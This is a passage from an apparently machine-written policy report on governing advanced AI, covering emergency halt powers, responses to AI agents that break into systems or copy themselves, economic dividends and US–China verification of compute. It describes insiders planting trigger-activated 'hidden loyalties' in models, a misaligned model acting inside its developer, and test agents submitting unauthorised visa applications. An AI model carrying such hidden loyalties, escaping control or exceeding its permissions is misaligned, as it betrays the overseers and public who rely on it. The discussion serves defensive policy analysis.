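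The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct parts of private industry for national defence, is no better suited to the job. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that what the Act allows depends entirely on what the government demands, and that Congress should set the rules for military AI. Forcing a company to supply a model is almost the opposite of forcing it to stop training one. The Act also lets the government allocate goods, and a government might try to use this power to divert computing resources from a training run. But presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals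 judge cited by Lawfare.

A plan that passed this test would name the official who takes the call and the person who can order a halt. It would set out the evidence they need and state that a halt can cover training and internal use. It would also protect companies from abuse of the power. In an essay published shortly before the June order, Amodei wanted the government to be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model after an outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. To act both quickly and fairly, the government could issue an emergency order that lapses after a couple of weeks unless independent assessors confirm the danger.

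### Response, recovery and defence

An order to stop may come too late if AI agents have already broken into outside systems or copied themselves elsewhere. Responders would then have to find every computer the agents were running on, get the owners to shut them down, and cancel any stolen passwords. They would also have to keep hospitals and power stations running in the meantime and decide when it was safe to reconnect them.

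OpenAI's blueprint mentions "model-containment playbooks" for such emergencies, an idea from an earlier OpenAI paper, but recommends only that agencies study whether these and other proposals are feasible and what they would cost. After the Hugging Face attack, American lawmakers called for a government-controlled "kill switch" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a switch could shut down a model on its developer's servers, but not copies elsewhere. It would also cut off everyone who relied on the model, as the June order did, so a plan for using it must include a fallback for essential services.

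The government has done more to prevent attacks than to prepare for an escape. The June executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse finds software flaws, confirms them and decides which to fix first. Setting priorities matters more as AI improves, because a model can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. The order also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-based defensive tools, and it makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

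OpenAI would add spending on rapid response and defences against biological attack, to make defensive capabilities grow faster than offensive ones. It would also ban federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. These defences work whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own. They do less against a misaligned model inside its own developer, because it doesn't need to break in.

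### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's task force is the closest thing the United States has to a central planning body for AI. Clayton chairs it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

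The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Hindustan Times, it will study biological threats and threats to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, then recommend how the government should improve its response. Its report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

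At the same meeting, members commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to loss of control. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Sacks will lead a risk study. He publicly defended the government's case against Anthropic in June, so independent reviewers are more important if the study covers how to judge a disputed danger.

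Three committees split the rest of the work. Michael is responsible for reporting and response, Kupor for critical infrastructure and Ferguson for law enforcement. A separate group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will see that companies carry out the White House accord. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's task force, which dates from 5 November, will work with Clayton's group.

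Michael's reporting system is the most promising part so far. It is meant to warn the government early when a laboratory suffers a breach or a hack, or when someone gets past a model's safeguards. An incident at Anthropic shows why this matters. MeriTalk reported in October that AI agents the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The incident had only recently come to light. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the task force's leaders warning companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification".

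It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The charter reportedly asks whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Both can punish a company after it breaks an existing law, but a company whose model has crossed a dangerous threshold may not have broken any.

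The task force later used the accord to set some deadlines when it met six of the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

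The task force's report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October. That is the day after that second deadline, so its members will have almost no evidence of whether the accord works. They may have until 12 February, because the White House said that the first meeting formally established the group for 120 days. The task force's published work so far does not settle who could order a company to stop training a model.

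Democrats question whether a temporary group can do this job. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She has a point, since the next president could dissolve it and drop its procedures, while a permanent CAISI would keep its staff. But a temporary group can start quickly, and its report could give Congress specific proposals to put into law.

### The AI Action Plan and other governments

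The administration already had a strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025. It dealt mainly with faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American AI. Critics complained that it left out superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because the plan has no condition for slowing down and does not cover what officials should do if AI begins to automate its own development.

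Some measures in America's AI Action Plan would belong in a transition plan. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, called for research on interpretability and control, and recommended adding AI to the procedures that agencies follow after a cyberattack. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a paper for a January hearing, treats the plan as a basis for legislation to promote American leadership in AI.

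Other governments have built different parts of a plan. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, but like CAISI it cannot block a release. The EU has more legal power, since its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers models on the European market, so it is better suited to a dangerous product than to a dangerous experiment inside an American laboratory. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials must prepare for, but this does not show that anyone has rehearsed a response.

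Countries that depend on American models also need to plan for losing access to them. After the June order, some European lawmakers said the EU needed its own AI.

### A single national project

A government could settle who is in charge more drastically by merging the leading companies' work into one project under its control. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher examine a version of this idea, the "US National Project", but do not favour it.

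A merged project's main safety advantage is time. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. On its own, it could spend three months on safety before an American competitor overtook it, while a merged project could spend nine. The merged project would also have the central control over safeguards that Barnett and Scher describe, and a single director could halt a training run without wondering whether a competitor would carry on.

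But a project like this would give enormous power to the people who controlled it. In February, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance because it was a separate company. If the government ran the only frontier project, the project's staff could still object, but no independent company could withhold the technology. Congress could require outside auditors, limits on how the government uses the models, and the consent of several officials for dangerous decisions. These safeguards would help, but they would have to restrain a government with more capable AI than anyone else in the country, including the courts and the press.

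The project could also provoke rivals. China might see a merger of America's best laboratories as a bid for permanent dominance, and respond by merging its own laboratories or sabotaging the project. If that response cut America's lead from nine months to four, most of the extra time for safety would disappear. Letting foreign inspectors in might reassure China, but it would make the project's secrets harder to keep.

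Ending competition between companies would also make AI development less safe. Separate companies try different methods and have an interest in finding faults in each other's models. Plan A relies on this by having AIs from several companies and countries monitor one another. If every model in a national project descended from the same one, they might all share a hidden flaw. Security rules could also drive away researchers. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls on foreign employees' access to model weights would make it very hard for American companies to attract the foreign researchers they depend on, and a secret government project would probably face the same problem.

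The government already works with AI companies in a looser way. Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that 24 companies agreed to work with the Energy Department's national laboratories on AI for scientific research under the Genesis Mission. The companies remain separate businesses, and the programme does not put anyone in charge of frontier development.

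The strongest argument against a merger is that the government could gain most of the extra time without one. A law that slowed every American company equally would provide the same nine months in the example, while leaving several companies to check one another. The law would need inspectors who could detect cheating, so it would depend on CAISI's staff and access. A merger becomes easier to defend if regulators cannot make such a law work, or if companies cannot protect their models from theft.

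### Measures that help in any case

Governments can act before settling that argument. Some measures are "low-regret", meaning they would be worth taking even if superintelligence were decades away. The table gives examples.

| Measure | Use if superintelligence is decades away | Use if it arrives within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws in critical software | Fewer successful attacks by criminals and foreign states | Fewer ways for AI agents to spread |
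| Staff and secure computers for CAISI | Better advice on the AI that government buys | An independent check on whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| Prompt incident reports | Companies learn from one another's failures | Officials hear of a loss of control sooner |
| Defences against biological attack | Better protection from natural epidemics | Better protection from weapons designed with AI |
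| Emergency exercises | Practice for ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts | Officials know whom to call and what they can order |

Each of these proposals has drawbacks. A central record of software flaws would be valuable to any spy who stole it, and companies may report fewer incidents if they expect punishment for each one. A government can fix both problems as it goes along, by limiting access to the record and treating prompt reports leniently. A national project is much harder to undo, because the companies would have lost their staff and independence. The stronger export controls on chips that OpenAI calls for fall somewhere in between in how hard they are to undo. They might preserve an American lead that could allow more time for safety work, but they could also make it harder to reach an agreement with China.

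Building up CAISI could take years, while an emergency exercise needs only a few weeks and participants from the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and the AI companies. They could start with the Friday afternoon call to see who believes they have the authority to order a halt.

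## Jobs, income and the distribution of power

Halting dangerous models does not help people who lose their jobs to safe ones. Technical safety also does not determine whose orders an AI system follows or who receives the money it earns. A system could pass every safety test and still leave most people poorer, or help a president stay in office after losing an election.

Suppose a firm pays $80 million a year in wages for work that AI could do at a running cost of $20 million. A developer with a monopoly can charge close to $80 million and keep most of the $60 million gain. If several developers compete, the price falls towards $20 million, and the gain goes to the firm's owners or, once rival firms also use AI, to its customers. The former staff share in the gain only as customers or shareholders. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the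 top 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares.

Some specialists in AI risk rank these problems alongside cyberweapons. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 20*, describes an assessment for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts gave five dangers more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if the world manages them well. Two of the five were "inequality and unemployment" and "power centralization".

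### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, sets out 20 ideas for governments, about half of them economic. It calls them "intentionally early and exploratory", and most lack the details needed to carry them out.

| Proposal | Amount | Trigger | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | None | None | Policymakers and AI companies would settle the funding |
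| Higher taxes on capital and AI profits | No rates | None | None named |
| Trials of a shorter week | 32 hours at full pay | Permanent if output holds up | Employers and unions |
| "Right to AI" | Free or low-cost access, no budget | None | None named |
| Extra support for displaced workers | None | Indicators crossing thresholds, with no figures | None named |

The wealth fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open where the money would come from. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. A fund that kept all those shares would own about 5% of each company after two years and about 22% after ten.

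Senator Bernie Sanders's fund bill is far more specific. The government would take 50% of the shares of any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, and a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend to pay every American $1,000 a year. That dividend would total $350 billion, which is enough to cover the payments, but $1,000 would not replace anyone's wages. The sales threshold is also crude, because a company would owe nothing just below it and lose half its shares just above it.

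Any such fund gives the state a financial interest in the companies it has to regulate. If a regulator stopped a dangerous training run, the fund might lose value and voters might receive smaller payments. OpenAI's version reduces this conflict of interest by spreading the investments across the economy, while Sanders's concentrates them in AI.

On tax, The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists higher capital gains taxes for the richest, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes "related to automated labor". Firms that keep and train their workers would get incentives linked to wages. The case for changing the tax base is strong. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, estimates that 84% of US federal revenue comes from labour, so if taxable earnings fell by a quarter and nothing else changed, the government would lose about 21% of its revenue.

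Which tax would fill the gap depends on how much competition the AI developer faces. In the example of the $80 million firm, a tax on the developer's profits would raise a lot of revenue if the developer had a monopoly, but very little if rivals forced it to sell at cost. The gain would then take the form of lower prices, which a sales tax could capture but a profits tax could not. The RAND paper adds that AI sold at cost could cause deflation, which would make the federal debt harder to repay.

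The trials of a shorter week are the most practical proposal. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* quotes the condition that the trials "hold output and service levels constant". Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours without losing output requires workers to produce 25% more per hour. That may be realistic for office staff with good AI tools, but a nurse cannot fit 40 hours of watching patients into 32. A shorter week also doesn't help people who have already lost their jobs. For them, OpenAI suggests work in childcare, healthcare, education and other personal services, with a "family benefit" for people who care for relatives, but the paper doesn't say who would pay for it.

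OpenAI proposes that everyone have a right to useful, affordable AI, and compares access to AI with literacy and electricity. It accepts that safety may require restrictions on the most powerful models. OpenAI has a financial interest in this proposal, because a government that guaranteed everyone access would probably buy some of it from OpenAI.

The support for displaced workers comes closest to having a proper trigger. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", and The Decoder adds that the extra help would end once conditions stabilise. An automatic rule would avoid waiting for Congress, which might take months to agree on emergency aid. But the choice of indicator matters, because a trigger based on the national unemployment rate might miss heavy losses in a single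 occupation. If an occupation with 1% of the workforce lost half its jobs, the national rate would rise by at most half a percentage point.

OpenAI is paying others to work on this through $1 million in grants for 14 projects, announced in August and described in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link signs of disruption to prepared policies. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation, which would cover the case that the national rate misses. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of raising revenue. Results are due in 2027, so until then the safety net's trigger has no numerical threshold.

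In its April paper, OpenAI proposes taxes that it would have to pay and warns that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Critics who saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", as Fortune (2026) reported, therefore go too far. However, OpenAI does not commit in the paper to any payment of its own into the fund.

### Plan A's citizen's dividend

Plan A includes figures that OpenAI's paper lacks. In its scenario, AI takes over most white-collar work during the 2030s, and the US government responds with a yearly payment to every citizen. According to Astral Codex Ten, the payment is $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for the extreme deflation that the plan expects. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, equivalent to doubling every four months.

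Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* attributes different figures to the plan: $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. These imply doubling roughly every eight months until 2035 and every 18 months after that. The two accounts may adjust for deflation differently, but neither is a precise forecast.

Four assumptions produce these sums.

- AI does most of the work. By 2033 the scenario has 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed, equivalent to 1.2 billion people working without rest. By 2035 AI accounts for 85% of labour.
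- The supply of computing power keeps growing very quickly. Plan A pegs the dividend to it, so the payment can rise faster than the economy as a whole.
- The government collects a large part of the gains. It charges companies for permits to run chips and robots, and gives most of the money to American adults.
- Most other goods become much cheaper, so each dollar buys far more.

The dividend could rise this fast only if output grew extraordinarily quickly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. At that rate, output would grow only 2.9-fold in two years, while the dividend rises 64-fold. At 150% a year, a rate Astral Codex Ten uses as an illustration for the United States, output would grow 6.25-fold. The dividend's share of output would still have to grow about tenfold, so it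 would have to start at less than a tenth. A $25,000 payment would then require output of at least $256,000 per adult in 2033, more than double today's level. At that minimum, the dividend would take all output by 2035. For it to take less, growth would have to be even faster. The deflation adjustment makes this calculation less precise, since measured growth depends on which prices one uses, but the dividend clearly needs an economy unlike any that has existed.

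Because the permits fund the dividend, it also depends on the slowdown. A limit on chips and robots makes permission to run them scarce, so companies will pay a lot for it. If a country charged high fees on its own, its data centres might move abroad. Under Plan A they would have few places to go, because the United States and China agree to control the supply of chips jointly. Without that agreement, the dividend would probably need another source of money.

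### If growth is much slower

Paying $25,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $6.75 trillion a year at today's prices, close to the federal government's total current spending. The economy would have to be much larger for the government to afford even the first payment.

Most economists who have published forecasts expect far less growth than Plan A. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates that AI could add 1.5 percentage points (Goldman Sachs) or 2.8 points (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) to annual growth. After ten years, the American economy would be about 16% or 32% larger than otherwise. Starting from a $30 trillion economy, if the government collected a quarter of the extra output and divided it among all adults, each would receive about $4,500 or $8,800 a year. Both forecasts date from 2023, when AI was much less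 capable. But even in the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where output is 32% higher by 2030, the same policy would pay each adult only about $8,900 a year.

If growth is slower, the dividend becomes a modest supplement to wages. The design still works, because a dividend defined as a share of revenue adjusts to whatever AI earns. Slower growth may also mean fewer people lose their jobs, in which case a supplement could be enough.

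The dangerous case is heavy job losses with little growth. Suppose a firm can replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year with AI that costs $48,000. The firm has a reason to switch because it would save $2,000, but taxing away the entire saving would cover only 4% of the lost wage. If this happened in millions of jobs, the dividend would be smallest when people most needed it. A plan for this case needs support that rises with unemployment, as OpenAI's safety net would, and funding from ordinary taxes.

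Under Plan A, people outside the United States would receive much less than Americans. Benzinga reports that by 2035 the plan has America paying adults in other countries, apart from China, $10,000 a year each. That would transform many lives, but it is a hundredth of Benzinga's figure for Americans that year, $1 million. Astral Codex Ten calls including these countries a "nice gesture" because hardly any of them could do much with AI on their own, so their share would depend on American goodwill.

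### Preventing a seizure of power

Americans who lived on the dividend would depend on the government too. Workers can strike and their taxes fund the state, which gives it a reason to keep them reasonably content. It would have less reason to do so if its money came from data centre permit fees instead. Replacing workers with AI could also remove a long-standing protection against coups. Anyone trying to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them refuse, but AI that could do their jobs might comply.

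A small group could secretly control such AI by training a model to serve the group while appearing neutral. OpenAI's April paper calls this "hidden loyalties". An insider might add training examples that teach the model to favour one person when a particular cue appears. If that model helped to train its successors, they could inherit the loyalty. By the time the army and the courts used them, people might no longer remember which change had introduced it.

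Testing the finished model is a weak defence, because testers would have to find the cue that triggers the hidden loyalty. If the cue were any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possibilities to try. Stopping the insider from adding the loyalty is easier. The April paper proposes protecting model weights and training infrastructure, auditing models for hidden loyalties and monitoring high-risk uses "so no individual or internal faction can quietly use AI systems to concentrate power". It does not specify who would carry out the audits.

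Publishing training methods, as Plan A would require, also lets competitors reproduce the results, so a group inside one company is less likely to have abilities that nobody else can match. Outside researchers can question suspicious choices in the method, but they can't use it to detect a few poisoned examples among trillions of words. To find those, inspectors would need the actual training data and a record of who changed it. Publication also spreads efficient algorithms to people who may misuse them.

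Divided authority addresses problems that transparency misses. A company can require separate teams to approve changes to training data, and a government can require several officials to approve the use of AI in policing or war. This works only if the approvers are independent, so it does little if a chief executive or president can replace them all. The April paper also proposes updating freedom of information law so that citizens can use AI to examine what agencies have done, and deciding which records of AI use agencies must keep. Such records mostly expose abuse after it happens, which is useful as long as courts and voters can still act on it.

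Plan A eventually gives trusted AIs the power to block a coup. That would be a strong safeguard if the AIs were loyal to the constitution, but anyone who had planted a hidden loyalty in them could decide which orders they refused. Plan A would therefore have to rule out hidden loyalties before giving the AIs this power.

OpenAI has argued elsewhere that the best protection is a balance in which no small group of actors can dominate the rest. It rejects the most radical decentralisation, because a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be unbalanced.

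### Whether a slowdown concentrates power

Safety rules can also upset that balance. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but warns that "a handful of private companies" increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons rather than unlimited openness. The commons would be a shared resource for researchers, with enough money and computing power to compete with those companies.

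The objection is stronger against Plan A, which would put almost all advanced chips under the control of two governments. They would set the limit on capabilities, and the US government would also collect the permit fees and pay the dividend. Other countries would join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private companies would survive such a deal. The reader argues that a government would make the deal only if it believed superintelligence was coming, and that such a government would not leave superintelligence in private hands.

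Supporters such as Astral Codex Ten reply that a race concentrates power faster, because the first to automate AI research could leave everyone else behind within a year or two. Plan A keeps several companies at the frontier, makes their models available around the world and lets each government inspect the other's data centres. A slower pace also gives courts and legislatures time to respond.

This reply works well against a single company or country that tries to pull ahead, but less well against a government that uses permitted AI against its own citizens. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would look for forbidden training runs, and would have little reason to object if a president used an approved model to track political opponents. American inspectors would be no better placed to protect people in China.

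Protection against that kind of abuse has to come from domestic law. Congress could make the dividend a legal right that no official can withhold from an individual, and have separate bodies issue the permits and pay the dividend. Konwinski's commons could operate inside the inspected data centres, with a guaranteed share of computing power for universities and other independent researchers. None of this requires a deal with China, so Congress could begin before one exists.

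## A US–China agreement and how it would be checked

Slowing AI development is harder for one country alone than for several together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

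Neither government is likely to accept a limit unless it can tell whether the other is keeping to it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Verification could cover how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran, what people use the model for and how much computing power it takes. For a US–China deal, inspectors would need to establish that each country's declared computers are doing what it says, and that neither country has a large number of undeclared ones. Inspectors can examine declared computers directly, but to rule out undeclared ones they would have to search a whole country, and they could still miss some.

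### Plan A's chip controls

Plan A begins with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, make them. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. The blog calls this step easy because similar controls already exist, but the American ones are meant to keep the best chips away from China. Under Plan A, the United States would have to give Chinese officials a say over the supply of those chips, much of which comes from Taiwan.

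The governments would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of all the chips, which would leave 150,000 hidden if China had 10 million.

Next, the two countries would move the chips they had found to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and each country could inspect the other's. Monitoring equipment would show what the computers were doing, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went to whitesites too.

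Inspections can expose cheating, but they can't stop a country from openly leaving the agreement. Plan A therefore places data centres where the other side could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either country could attack the other's if it was willing to lose its own, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that broke the deal would lose much of the computing power it needed to benefit from doing so. Friedman criticises the Canada and Mongolia proposal in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

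### How much could stay hidden

Recent smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Plan A allows for 1.5% of China's chips to stay hidden, or about 30,000 out of 2 million. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is about 1.3 million, more than 40 times that amount.

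Smuggling would make customer records less useful, because the records are least reliable for chips whose buyers have disguised the destination. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China.

Inspectors would learn much more than outside researchers can, but only if the Chinese government cooperated and wanted the smuggled chips found. Smugglers hid these chips from American officials, not necessarily from Chinese ones, and many are presumably in ordinary data centres where an inspector could count them.

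The danger depends on the number of hidden chips as well as the percentage. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, ten times the 150,000 chips in the example above, because the supplement forecasts that the world will have far more computing power by then.

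The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As a simplified example, if all 10 million chips could develop a decisive AI system in two months, the 150,000 hidden chips would need 67 times as long, or about 11 years.

Better algorithms would shorten this. If the work each chip could do doubled every year, the hidden project would finish in about three years, and if it doubled every three years, the project would take about five and a half. This is one reason Plan A restricts research on algorithms. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on how well governments can hold back research, including research by the hidden project itself, which could pursue techniques everyone else had agreed to avoid.

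The deal's timing also matters, because if it began after AI had automated much of AI research, a hidden project could use that AI to find better algorithms. The scenario starts the deal about a year before AI automates coding, and one of its authors says an earlier start would be better still.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Plan A would let capabilities keep rising, partly because its authors expect any shutdown to collapse eventually. The MIRI draft would instead put into practice the long halt that Barnett and Scher favour, though people could go on using existing AI. The draft measures the size of a training run by the total number of calculations it takes, and gives these limits as examples:

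| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 calculations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 calculations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 calculations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars |

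Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 calculations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, 16 of them would reach the lower training limit in two weeks and the upper one in four years. The cap would therefore do a lot to stop small groups from carrying out prohibited runs, but much less to stop unapproved ones. The 150,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would reach the upper limit in less than four hours. A run of that size would not produce a frontier model, but a project with that many chips could go far beyond the limit, so a halt would require detecting hidden chips at least as reliably as Plan A does.

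Better algorithms would let the permitted training runs produce more capable models, so limits on computing power are not enough. Governments would enforce the ban on research by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

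The restrictions on algorithm research are the weakest part of the draft. It cites existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but anyone who builds those weapons needs materials that inspectors can look for. An idea for a better algorithm can stay in someone's head or a private notebook until it is ready to use.

Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting from present conditions. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and other countries would join over time. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could replace some inspections and allow more uses of the chips. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls, and those that pursued superintelligence would face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action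 to disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak sensitive information. Governments could also abuse their new powers, though the researchers think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but would become less effective as AI advances. They also see no political will for it yet.

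### Which checks work today

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some AI agreements. Checking what happens inside data centres would take more work, though the study thinks it is possible within a few years with serious effort. Together with the proposals above, its findings suggest roughly this order:

| Readiness | Method | What it could check |
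|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Chip sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections | Where large numbers of chips are |
| Usable now | Inspectors with physical access to chips | Whether anyone has moved or changed the equipment |
| One to two years or more | Taps on data centre networks | Whether computers are doing the declared work |
| A few years | A data centre that both countries trust | Sensitive records, without revealing their contents |
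| Needs further development | Tamper-resistant mechanisms in chips | What each chip is doing, with fewer inspections |
| Speculative | Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing else about the work | Whether a result came from the declared calculation |

The most important method for Plan A is the network tap. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps collect evidence about the work passing between computers. A separate group of computers repeats some of that work and checks whether the results match. If a data centre's operator claimed to be answering customers' questions while secretly training a model, some results would not match the declaration. Inspectors would receive only a report in an agreed format, so they could confirm compliance without seeing the model.

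Random sampling makes this practical. If 1% of a data centre's work were undeclared, checking 300 random pieces would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared piece. The operator must not know in advance which pieces inspectors will choose.

Each country would worry that the other had rigged the equipment to spy or cheat. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making the taps simple enough to inspect physically and leaving the complicated analysis to other computers. The country under inspection could also copy everything the taps sent out, to check that they were not leaking secrets.

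Checking how people use a finished model is a different problem from checking how a developer trains one. A contributor to the discussion of *A system overview* recommends checking use first, and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This would suit Plan A's opening stage, before new training resumes.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. That looks optimistic unless the effort becomes much larger. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a tap, cites a progress report by Amodo Design, a hardware company building prototypes. Of the 17 engineering areas the system needs, Amodo graded only four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

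Some checks might work technically but still face political obstacles. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political difficulties. A country might let inspectors into a data centre but would be much more reluctant to let a rival examine its drones.

Taps could also compromise ordinary users' privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that governments would have physical access to readable copies of what people ask AI and what it answers. Under Plan A, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stores this data. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion, a million times the size of the first group, would have none. One of the plan's authors replied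 that the plan would still work reasonably well if much more of the compute protected users' privacy. That change would be sensible if inspectors could still detect hidden training.

### Deterrence without a treaty

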